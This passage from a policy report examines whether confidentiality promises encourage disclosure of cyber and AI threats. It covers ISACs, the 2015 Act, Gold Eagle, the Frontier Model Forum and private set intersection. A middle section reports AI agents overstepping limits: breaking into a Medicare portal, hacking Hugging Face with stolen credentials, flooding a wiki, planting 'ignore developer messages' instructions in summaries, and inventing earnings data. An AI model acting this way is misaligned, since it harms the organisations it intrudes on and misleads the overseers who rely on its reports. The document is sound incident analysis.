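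ISACs publish little about who contributes information. Membership figures are easier to find, but they count members that only read information along with those that supply it, and the AIS record shows how misleading that can be. Even the survey of the Swiss center measured only how often members shared, not what proportion of the useful information came from the most active few.

Contributions may be more concentrated in AIS than in a typical ISAC, because a machine can forward millions of addresses, while a member who writes up attacks for colleagues can describe only a limited number each year. ISAC contributions are probably still uneven, since large banks and security firms see more attacks and employ more analysts than small members, many of which have nothing new to report. In the 2022 review, DHS OIG found that smaller companies and agencies often lacked the staff to put indicators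 into the required format, although they could send a report by email.

The federal side is also fragmented. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* found 14 federal agencies using 11 methods to share threat information with critical infrastructure. Two agencies dealt with all 16 sectors centrally, and the other 12 shared sector-specific information. GAO recommended better performance measures, which would have helped in judging the lapses.

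### Australia and Britain

Australia's limited-use rule has been in force since late 2024. The Australian Signals Directorate responded to over 1,100 cyber incidents in the year to June 2024 and over 1,200 in the year to June 2025, which included the rule's first seven months. This increase of about a tenth is consistent with the rule encouraging disclosure, but the directorate's own warnings could also explain it. In the year to June 2025 it warned organizations of malicious activity over 1,700 times, 83 percent more than the year before, and an organization that receives a warning has an obvious reason to talk to the agency whatever the law says. The incident count also includes government bodies, which don't need the rule.

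Britain relies less on statute. Its National Cyber Security Centre belongs to an intelligence agency and has no power to fine anyone. In September 2023 it agreed with the data protection regulator that it would get an organization's consent before passing on anything the organization had told it in confidence. The center handled 371 incidents in the year before the agreement, 430 in the year after and 429 in the year after that, but it classed 204 of the 429 as nationally significant, compared with 89 a year earlier.

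The British total stayed flat while serious attacks more than doubled. That total presumably depends on how many incidents the center has the staff to handle, and perhaps on what it chooses to count, at least as much as on companies' willingness to report. Neither country's figures show what companies would have reported without the promise of confidentiality. A more informative statistic would be the share of known victims that contacted the agency before it contacted them.

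### Is protection sufficient, or necessary?

Legal protection is not enough to sustain sharing. The Act's terms did not change from 2017 to 2024, yet the number of indicators shared each year varied by a factor of 15. Geller reported that the White House was still worried in December 2026 that it knew too little about mounting threats, even though companies had mostly enjoyed the protection for more than a decade.

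It is hard to say whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is necessary. Information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) were exchanging information for more than 15 years before the Act, so companies can share information without it, but the process was slow. Ari Schwartz of the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, recalled that before the Act a sharing group could need months, and occasionally years, to settle its antitrust and privacy terms (Friedman, 2025, *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015*). The coalition's members want the law renewed, but Schwartz was describing events they took part in, and his account is more specific than a forecast.

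According to GAO's *Implementation of CISA 2015*, organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information before the Act, which led the government to build automated tools for sharing it. Because the new channel and the new protection arrived together, the early growth of AIS, from 104 participants in 2016 to 304 in 2020, doesn't show which of them attracted companies. A lapse in the Act removes the protection but leaves the channel and the standard agreements in place, which may be one reason the lapses of 2025 and 2026 did so little visible damage.

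Justice Department officials told inspectors general that companies still worried about antitrust law, and about regulatory consequences if they cooperated with law enforcement, although the Act has provisions on both. These companies may not know what the Act covers, or they may doubt that the government will respect it. They may also be worried about the parts of an investigation that go beyond threat indicators, where the Act doesn't help.

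The fear that prosecutors will use shared information looks exaggerated on the record so far. The Justice Department doesn't track how often it uses information shared under the Act in criminal cases, but senior prosecutors of computer intrusions could not recall any case in which it had served as evidence, according to the Intelligence Community's Office of Inspector General. Since the Act allows such use, that restraint is worth publicizing. Counting the cases and publishing the number each year would make the existing promise more believable, cost little, and require no new law.

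AIS probably declined more because its feed was not useful than because of the law, since agencies and companies left at the same rate and complained about the same feed. The evidence is circumstantial, and part of the decline may come from the effort of connecting to the system or from better commercial products. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. On this record, an agency with that budget would do better to check its indicators before sending them out than to draft stronger confidentiality promises.

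## What AI companies have disclosed so far

No publicly known disclosure by an AI company in 2025 or 2026 clearly depended on a promise of confidentiality. Victims, outside researchers and rival companies prompted several of these disclosures, and in other cases the company had its own reasons to disclose. The most likely exception is the set of cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI shared with the US government, but the companies have withheld most of the details outsiders would need to determine whether that disclosure depended on confidentiality.

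### The cryptographic weaknesses

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They have not said which agency they told. They are also withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't tell how promptly they reported the weaknesses.

The government made the first public announcement on December 2, when three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography now in use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). SI stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Private consultation with the companies had kept the methods secret, but officials gave the public conflicting accounts of the danger. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the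 NSA, in its own notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

The 2015 Act was in force during those months and probably covered the reports. A company that reported directly to the NSA would probably not have had the Act's immunity from lawsuits, but it is hard to see who would sue a company for finding a flaw in mathematics it did not invent. No reporting law clearly applied, because the discovery had injured nobody.

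The companies had strong reasons to report even without a special promise of confidentiality. Their systems rely on the affected cryptography, and both have moved up its replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027. They could not solve the problem alone, because everyone else has to replace it too. They also pointed out that foreign laboratories are doing research as well and might find the same weaknesses. In terms of the sharing condition, the benefit was large and the legal risk was small.

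Secrecy may still have affected how much the two companies told officials. A company that expected a leak might have described the problem in general terms and withheld the method. Neither company has said what the government promised in return. Their joint statement mentions no limit on what the government may do with the findings, such as a ban on using them to read other countries' communications.

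### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal belonging to the Australian federal agency Services Australia. According to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI had asked the agent to find the government's per-person spending on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the figure, discovered a way into the nonpublic part of the portal, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

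A minister later released nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct the response.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| August 12, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
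| September 11 | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator learn of it | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only because it began reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face incident in July. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of delay. A promise of confidentiality could therefore have shortened only the roughly 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email.

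Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information". This explanation does not include legal fear, but a company under investigation would have good reason to leave that out, and the government was considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

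OpenAI's report was still inaccurate after the extra month. OpenAI told Services Australia by email that there was no evidence the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement of September 28 listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI also described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox for tips from the public. That may partly explain why staff spent several days checking a flaw before senior officials heard that an American company's AI had broken into a government system.

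Australia's limited-use rule probably did not protect the email, because OpenAI did not send it to either of the bodies the rule covers. Even where the rule applies, it does not prevent prosecution, and whether it would cover a company whose own software carried out the intrusion is unclear. The email did not stay secret, because Australia's ABC News obtained it. Government staff themselves wanted secrecy because they worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

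Australia had no reporting duty specifically for AI incidents, although the government is considering one. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry that they would welcome such a duty. They may have said so partly to placate angry legislators, but it suggests that neither company was making its cooperation conditional on secrecy.

Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, so discovery by the victim can't explain the disclosure, but public pressure might. On September 4, outside researchers exposed a different episode involving OpenAI's agents, and the company promised new disclosure standards the next day. It emailed Services Australia less than a week later, when it had had a record of the breach for about four weeks. The timing suggests that pressure played a part, but OpenAI was also contacting many other affected organizations and had notified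 more than 100 worldwide by early October.

### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems several days before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, according to *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own* (Moon, 2026). Until then, OpenAI had not known that its models were involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. Once Hugging Face was investigating, OpenAI had little to gain from staying silent.

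The episode that researchers exposed in September had a similar history. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly. The company also said it was working with dozens of regulators around the world, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. It may have told some of them about the wiki in confidence, but that statement does not show whether it did.

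On September 16, OpenAI published six more cases along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, a model added to its work summaries instructions to ignore developer messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. In another, a model searched public code for leaked access keys, then invented earnings data when it could not find the real figures. OpenAI said it had observed the behavior within the previous six months, while *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) dates the earliest incident to October 2025. Both could be right if OpenAI noticed some incidents long after they happened.

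Under the framework, any employee may flag a suspected case. OpenAI says it will publish cases that need no further investigation within six business days, and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which generally involve other organizations, take longer and have no deadline. The Medicare breach would presumably have been one of these, so the framework sets no deadline for the incidents that a foreign government would most want to hear about. Legal and security obligations can also delay publication of the details.

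Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily and hoped to inform shared standards and regulations, according to Fried and Sabin. A company that publishes its own standard first may well influence the rules that later bind it. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16.

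A promise of confidentiality can't explain why OpenAI published these reports, and a legal duty probably doesn't either. Several of the cases involved concealment, but a model that invents earnings data hardly raises catastrophic risk enough to trigger California's rule on deceptive models. Public pressure most likely explains the timing of the framework, which came less than two weeks after the wiki report.

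### Claude models in real systems

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). Anthropic examined more than 141,000 transcripts, found three cases in which Claude models had reached real organizations' systems, and published the results on July 30.

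The models were supposed to attack simulated targets without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left them connected. One model accessed a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm.

Two of the three organizations had not noticed anything before Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). The article does not name the organizations or mention any report to a government. As in the Medicare case, Anthropic could probably have kept at least two of the incidents secret, and no reporting law clearly applied.

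The theory of unraveling offers an explanation. Before July 21, hardly anyone outside the labs was asking whether a cybersecurity test had escaped onto the internet. After OpenAI's disclosure, customers and officials knew that this could happen and that other developers ran similar tests, so a developer that said nothing might appear to be hiding something. Admitting an incident had also become less embarrassing. Meta and Google later confirmed their own incidents, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

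If OpenAI had told only a US agency about Hugging Face, in a confidential report, Anthropic might not have searched its transcripts, and two organizations might still not know that a model had entered their systems. The agency could have warned other developers privately, but it would have had to do so quickly and without revealing its source.

### Reports on misuse and software flaws

Anthropic also published accounts of Russian malware developers, Yemeni rocket builders and virologists using a reseller, without any obvious duty to do so or special promise of confidentiality. Publishing these cases helps the company's reputation by showing that it catches people who misuse its models. But Anthropic also disclosed that some of the rocket builders' requests got through, which a purely promotional report would probably have left out.

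Outsiders can't see what Anthropic told officials, so they can't tell whether confidentiality led the company to share details that it left out of its published accounts. If Anthropic gave officials fuller accounts, the 2015 Act would protect mainly the material on malware.

Companies handle flaws in other people's software more routinely. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* calls for reporting them privately to the vendor or maintainer and, by default, not on public bug trackers. This secrecy protects the software's users until a patch is ready. Companies keep these reports private by professional convention, without a government promise of confidentiality, and usually send them to another company or a volunteer.

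### Which explanation fits best

| Case | What prompted it | Legal protection | Time from discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic weaknesses | The companies needed others to act | Probably the 2015 Act | Withheld |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI's internal review, and perhaps public pressure | None apparent | About 29 days |
| Hugging Face | The victim's investigation | None needed for a public statement | Days after the victim's announcement |
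| OpenAI's six cases | Probably the wiki report | None needed | Up to 11 months after the behavior |
| Claude in real systems | OpenAI's disclosure | None apparent | A week at most |
| Anthropic's misuse reports | Reputation and warning others | None needed for the public version | Varies |

OpenAI seems to have been quicker to report flaws in other companies' software than its own models' conduct. According to Willison, the agents that later reached Hugging Face had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that OpenAI used to store software packages. OpenAI patched and reported that flaw after an outage on July 4. But the Medicare breach went unreported in its files for about four weeks, and OpenAI acknowledged the wiki episode only after outsiders published it.

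If a government promise could speed up any of these disclosures, it would probably be companies' reports of break-ins by their own agents. Those reports invite an investigation, whereas reporting someone else's flaw admits no fault. Limits on how the government uses the reports, or immunity, would address companies' fear of investigation better than secrecy would. But there is little evidence that either protection would speed up disclosure. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models within a week without either one, and Kwon attributed OpenAI's delay to uncertainty about the facts.

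### Reports that nobody sees

These cases can't show that confidentiality has little effect, because outsiders only know about incidents that became public. Suppose AI companies learn of 100 serious threats in a year. They report 40 to a government in confidence, including 30 they would have hidden without a promise of secrecy. Victims and journalists expose another 15, the companies publish 15 themselves, and 30 stay hidden. The public sees 30 cases. Without the promise, the companies would have made only 10 confidential reports, but the public would have seen the same 30 cases.

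The confidential reports that become public are also unrepresentative of confidential reports in general. The cryptographic weaknesses became known because fixing them requires millions of organizations to replace their encryption. No one would need to announce a report about a jailbreak that one company can block. The Medicare email became public partly because the response to it went badly. An agency that received a similar email through the right channel and fixed the flaw the next day might never mention it.

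OpenAI has probably sent many notices that the public has never read about. It had notified more than 100 organizations by early October but had published only 19 cases by the middle of that month. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one case can affect several organizations. Most of the material that companies exchange through the Frontier Model Forum is not public either.

The bias could also hide failures. A developer that found a dangerous capability, took legal advice and told nobody would not appear in the public record either. More than 100 notices from one company do not show how many incidents other companies decided not to disclose.

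### Records that would allow a test

A real test of whether confidentiality guarantees encourage disclosure would need a record of every serious incident, including those the company never reported. The record would show when the company discovered each incident, confirmed it and told a government, what kind of information it shared, and which legal protection it relied on. It would also show whether a victim or journalist already knew. Companies and agencies could publish aggregate figures, such as the number of confidential reports in each half-year and the typical delay in reporting, without describing any incident.

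AI companies should already have much of this information. Under OpenAI's disclosure policy, a program manager keeps records of the flaws the company reports to others, and its new framework should produce a list of the cases that employees flag, including those the company decides not to publish. Anthropic publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities it has reported to open-source maintainers, most of them privately. Neither company appears to publish a similar count of its confidential reports to governments.

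The delay between discovery and reporting would be a better measure than the number of reports, because it depends more directly on the company's decision. A company can make the delay look shorter by recording the discovery later, so the measure would still need careful definition. An outside evaluator with access to internal logs could check for late recording.

The White House memo of December 7 creates an opportunity for such a test, because agencies are unlikely to finish their proposals at the same time. If one agency adopted a protection in March and another in September, researchers could compare how reporting delays changed at each over those six months. Because there are so few frontier AI developers, the comparison would have to include banks, utilities and other companies that report to the same agencies. The agencies would also need to start recording dates now, so that they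 could compare delays before and after the protections begin.

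## How a shared database of AI threats can be built

In July 2026 the United States opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI, before publishing any confidentiality terms for it. A clearinghouse receives reports from many sources, checks them and passes them to those who can act. Gold Eagle handles only software flaws, and a database that also took jailbreaks, misuse reports and test results would be harder to build. This is partly because few companies could have written each report, so its source would be easier to guess.

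### Gold Eagle

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on June 2 in section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The section gave the Treasury 30 days to form a body that would keep organizations from scanning the same code twice, confirm the flaws they found, and decide which patches to distribute first. The White House (2026) announced the launch of the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, 12 days after the deadline. It was already receiving reports by then.

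The Treasury manages Gold Eagle with help from CISA and the Defense Department, and the order gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a consulting role. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would handle daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

Participation in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is voluntary. The White House credited open-source groups and infrastructure companies with helping to build it but named none of them. Anthropic's Mythos is among the models that will search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

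The order itself gives contributors no guarantee of confidentiality. Section 2(d) lacks the confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements that the order calls for in its section on government access to unreleased models. The order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, and it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

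### From submission to publication

*CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes how a report moves through the system, as CISA explained it in August. Gold Eagle takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, checks them and merges duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure, in which the software's maker learns of a flaw before the public does, lead to a case in an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). CISA sponsors VINCE, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute hosts it.

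The institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) then decides whether to take the case. It may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or the center lacks staff. If it accepts, it contacts the software's maker, helps develop and test a patch, and tries to share the patch privately with other companies whose products contain the same code. It usually shows the maker and the reporter a draft notice a week or two before publishing it.

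CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default deadline of 45 days for publishing a vulnerability, whether or not a patch exists. The center may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if fixing it requires changing a technical standard. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found would presumably need more than 45 days.

VINCE gives reporters some anonymity. CERT/CC passes a reporter's name to the software's maker unless the reporter objects, and its *For Reporters* suggests a pseudonym and a disposable email address for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. But everyone who joins a case can read the initial report, and the reporter cannot edit it once CERT/CC has accepted or declined it. Several software makers may join one case, so a company should leave out anything it would not want a competitor to read.

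The center's policy also allows it to tell people outside the case about a flaw before publication, including trusted experts, makers whose products are not vulnerable, infrastructure operators at risk, and its sponsors. A company that wants to keep a flaw from a particular government agency therefore cannot rely on VINCE's ordinary rules.

### The missing terms

VINCE's rules are public, but Gold Eagle's were not when it opened. On July 29, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that the administration had released no guidance on the confidentiality of submissions. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) pointed out the same day that nobody had explained how long findings would stay among participants, or whether a software company could warn its own customers in the meantime. In September, the law firm Wiley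 Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) mentioned participation contracts only as a possible source of protection.

The administration says the 2015 Act protects contributors. A senior White House official said that unless the Act is renewed, "this effort is fundamentally challenged", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. But K&L Gates warned companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government, or that it goes through the channel the Act requires for immunity. CISA could probably remove much of this doubt by confirming in writing that Gold Eagle is part of Homeland Security's official channel.

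Banks have a particular reason to want that confirmation. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reported a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting vulnerabilities could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the Treasury, so a national bank that reports a flaw in its own systems is telling its regulator's parent department.

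Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal immigration agency, also predicts that unclear protections will make companies hesitate to share information, especially about flaws that have no fix yet, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The government does not appear to have published how many companies submit reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the missing terms have kept anyone away.

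### What the critics say

Cybersecurity Dive asked security experts about Gold Eagle a month after its launch. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor saw no need for it and would have preferred to restaff CISA, which Congress had already made responsible for warning people about flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought that checking reports, merging duplicates and routing fixes would be valuable if the government did it well, but argued that the Treasury lacks the relationships with researchers and software makers that this work depends on. CISA says it is helping to run the clearinghouse, which partly answers her objection.

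Dan Lorenc of the software security firm Chainguard considered the worry about false reports somewhat outdated. Anthropic's figures support him, since outside firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed. But Anthropic has a strong model and pays for those reviews, and people with weaker tools will probably submit more false reports.

Capacity is a more serious problem. Moussouris said CERT/CC does not have enough analysts for a program of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. The institute replied that automation and AI will analyze and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC. That should help with sorting, but somebody still has to persuade software makers to respond, including the volunteers who maintain many open-source projects.

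A central store of unpatched flaws also attracts hackers. If Gold Eagle took in 1,000 flaws a month and held each for 45 days, it would have about 1,500 on file at any time, and an intruder could take them all at once. Cutting the holding time to 15 days would reduce that to about 500. Administrators told reporters in July that they were building a way to distribute flaws without leaks, but faster patching would also protect contributors.

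Industry has started rival projects, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from Chainguard. Lorenc expects a flowchart for each flaw showing whom to tell and in what order. CISA describes Gold Eagle as a supplement to such efforts. Most people who find a flaw will probably still report it first to whoever maintains the software.

### The other schemes

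The Frontier Model Forum's exchange covers jailbreaks and other information that Gold Eagle does not. The capabilities of concern that members report may include weapons development, offensive hacking and model autonomy, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, described the exchange in testimony as a private channel, separate from what the Forum publishes.

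The best-known use of the channel protects the members' own business. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to detect attempts to copy their models through distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). US authorities estimate that this copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Although the three companies compete fiercely, they shared information when each had a lot to gain, as the sharing condition predicts. This gives little assurance that they would share as readily about a threat that mainly endangers other people.

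An article in Just Security argues that antitrust fears have still held back a coordinated response to distillation. It also notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any startup or smaller company belongs to the Forum. Developers outside the group could therefore remain unaware of a jailbreak that works on many models.

MITRE opened its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024. The scheme extends ATLAS, MITRE's public catalog of techniques attackers use against AI systems. Anyone can describe an incident on a web form, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing it with a vetted community. That community began with more than 15 organizations, including banks, security firms and technology companies, and those who submit an incident can be considered for membership. MITRE does not appear to publish how many incidents it receives, so it is hard to judge whether the promise of anonymity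 has encouraged many submissions.

The proposed AI-ISAC would extend the familiar ISAC model to AI, but CISA had not finished it in February 2026, and it does not seem to have launched since. Others have proposed a threat fusion center, where analysts from companies, police and intelligence agencies would work side by side. They could compare a classified tip about a hacking group with a developer's account logs, which neither side could do alone. But investigators would also see the developer's admissions, so the center would need stricter limits on how information is used than an ISAC does.

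| Scheme | Host | What it takes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA | Software flaws found by AI | Operating since July 2026 |
| Forum exchange | Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Operating among members under a 2025 agreement |
| AI Incident Sharing | MITRE | Attacks on AI systems and their failures | Open since October 2024 |
| AI-ISAC | Not settled | AI security threats | Unfinished in February 2026 |
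| Threat fusion center | Not settled | Company reports combined with intelligence | Proposal |

### What to collect, and who should hold it

A new database should leave out information that existing systems already handle. Michael Daniel told CyberScoop that it might turn out that "phishing is still phishing" even when attackers use AI. If so, an ISAC can handle a malicious address from an AI-written phishing campaign like any other malicious address. No existing system handles jailbreaks, weapons-related misuse or capability results in this way, and a database limited to them would receive fewer but more important reports.

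The complaints about Automated Indicator Sharing suggest that a shared database should not collect whatever a machine can send. A report should at least explain what happened, how sure the company is, and who could act on the information. Asking for much more would be a mistake, because the Swiss managers shared less when sharing took time. A developer could send a short first report, and an analyst could then ask for the rest.

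The choice of host matters most to companies that distrust their regulator, as many pilots did before NASA took over their reports. The Software Engineering Institute looks like a similar host. According to K&L Gates, it is a federally funded research and development center, and such centers must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so that firms can trust them with sensitive data.

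But the institute must fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Defense Department, and K&L Gates thinks this could conflict with what contributors expect. Its record on secrecy is also mixed. Gal-Or and Ghose give examples of an alleged leak and a hack, both involving CERT/CC. It has since earned the trust Moussouris describes through decades of routine work. It would still be a better place to send jailbreak reports than the Treasury, if its contract limited what sponsors could see.

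### Why removing the name is not enough

Suppose six developers are equally likely to have sent an anonymous report about a jailbreak. The report mentions a feature that only three of them offer, so a reader's chance of guessing the source rises from one in six to one in three. If the reader works for one of those three and knows it didn't send the report, the chance is one in two. A release date or a distinctive way of describing filters might be enough to identify the source.

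The host could remove those details to protect the source, but defenders may need them. If the jailbreak exploits the way a model reads long documents, for example, another developer has to know that before it can test its own model for the same weakness. Without that fact, the report would be nearly useless.

A report can also reveal whom it concerns even if the host hides who sent it. If an independent researcher finds a jailbreak in a particular model, the host can withhold the researcher's name but not the developer's, which is part of the finding. Gold Eagle mostly avoids this problem because the AI company that finds a flaw is reporting on someone else's product.

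More contributors would make it harder to tell who submitted a report. If cloud providers, security firms and researchers report to the same database, a warning about a hacking group could have come from any of dozens of sources. The host could also hold less urgent reports and release several together, so that the timing reveals less about who sent them. Neither method does much to hide the source of a report on an unreleased model, so the developer has to rely on limits on who may read it and what they may do with it.

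### Matching lists without showing them

Some useful comparisons don't require a shared database. A customer banned by one developer may turn to another, so two developers might like to know which customers they have both banned, without showing each other the rest of their lists.

Two companies could exchange hashes, which are scrambled versions of each entry that nobody can directly unscramble. But either company could hash every entry it suspects the other holds and look for matches. There are only about 4.3 billion internet addresses of the older type (IPv4), and a computer can hash all of them in minutes.

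Private set intersection prevents this kind of guessing. In one common method, the companies agree on a large prime number and turn each entry into a number. Each company raises its numbers to a secret power, divides by the prime and keeps the remainder. They then exchange the results, and each applies its own secret power to the other's numbers. The order of the powers makes no difference:

(x^a)^b = (x^b)^a

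An entry on both lists therefore ends up as the same number. In a small example, the prime is 23, the first company's secret power is 3, and the second's is 5. Both companies have banned the customer whose entry is 4.

| Entry | After its owner's power | After both powers |
|---|---|---|
| First company: 4 | 18 | 3 |
| First company: 7 | 21 | 14 |
| Second company: 4 | 12 | 3 |
| Second company: 10 | 19 | 5 |

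The number 3 appears twice in the last column, so the companies have found their common customer. The first company sees 19 and 5 for the second company's other entry, but it can't work back to 10 without the second company's secret power. With a prime as small as 23, anyone could try every power, so real systems use numbers far too large for that. Google's Password Checkup uses a related method to tell people whether a password has leaked without learning the password.

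This technique fits the evidence on why companies share, because a match immediately gives both sides something useful and a company has to enter data to learn anything. It also leaves no central file for a hacker to steal or a plaintiff to demand, although each company still has its own records.

Its ordinary version finds only exact matches, so it misses a reworded jailbreak or a banned customer who opens a new account with a new email address and payment card. A match also does not show why the other company banned the customer, and the reason may be only an unpaid bill.

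A dishonest participant could fill its list with a rival's likely customers and learn which of them the rival had banned. The mathematics alone can't detect an invented entry, but companies can limit the number of entries and let an auditor check that each one refers to a real ban. They should also keep ordinary customers out of the comparison, because the antitrust exemption in the 2015 Act does not cover exchanges of customer lists.

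### Who may read a report, and for what

Most databases put one label on a whole report. Labeling each field separately would work better for AI threats, because the people who need a malicious address seldom need to know whose model helped write the malware. A water utility could receive the address under TLP:GREEN, while only a few safety engineers received the jailbreak, under TLP:RED. The host would have to write each part so that it makes sense on its own, which takes staff time.

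In a shared database of AI threats, limits on how reports can be used deserve more attention than secrecy, since readers may guess who sent a report. Reynard considered such limits essential even for NASA's anonymous reports. A workable rule would bar regulators from using a report against the company that sent it but let them investigate the same facts with their own powers.

Contributors should also ask for a ban on offensive use of their reports. An intelligence agency could exploit an unpatched flaw to spy on foreign networks, and would then have a reason to delay the patch. The NSA advises on Gold Eagle, and the Defense Department sponsors the institute that hosts VINCE. None of the purposes that the 2015 Act permits obviously covers such spying, but that limit doesn't apply to reports that fall outside the Act. No one has publicly accused Gold Eagle of this, and agencies with no such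 plans could easily agree to a written ban.

### When a report should expire

A single deadline would work badly for some information. VINCE's 45-day deadline works for ordinary software flaws because publication pushes the maker to issue a patch and lets users know to install it. Publishing a jailbreak after 45 days could do harm if no developer can block it yet. The following periods would be reasonable starting points.

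| Information | When restrictions end | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious address | After 30 days without new activity | The host deletes it |
| Software flaw | When a patch is out, or after 45 days by default | The host publishes it |
| Jailbreak | When the affected developers have blocked it | The host publishes a general description without the prompts |
| Misuse report | When investigators close the case | The host keeps only a statistical record |
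| Dangerous capability | When other models can match it, or at a review every six months | The host publishes a summary |

Without the review date in the last row, a developer would have an incentive to keep a finding secret indefinitely. On that date, the host must decide whether secrecy still protects anyone besides the company. Deleting old entries also limits what a hacker can steal and spares defenders some of the stale warnings that Treasury officials complained about in CISA's feed.

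### What contributors should get back

A developer that reports a jailbreak should quickly learn whether others have seen it, whether attackers are using it, and which fixes have worked. Giving this kind of feedback is the choice with the best evidence behind it, including the Swiss and ENISA surveys and praise from hospitals for the feedback they received.

A host could reserve such analysis for companies that contribute, which would discourage free riding. MITRE applies a mild version of this rule by linking membership to submitting an incident. The host should still send urgent warnings to organizations that don't contribute. Withholding an alert from a hospital that has never reported anything could harm its patients, who aren't responsible for its failure to report.

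The host also has to show that reporting accomplishes something. Moussouris urged the government to set a baseline for Gold Eagle immediately, since otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The baseline would be more useful if it measured the time from submission to patch, the share of reports that another finder had already made, and the share of alerts that led someone to act, rather than the number of flaws received. NASA counted the alerts that led to action in its first three months.

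### One report, from intake to statistic

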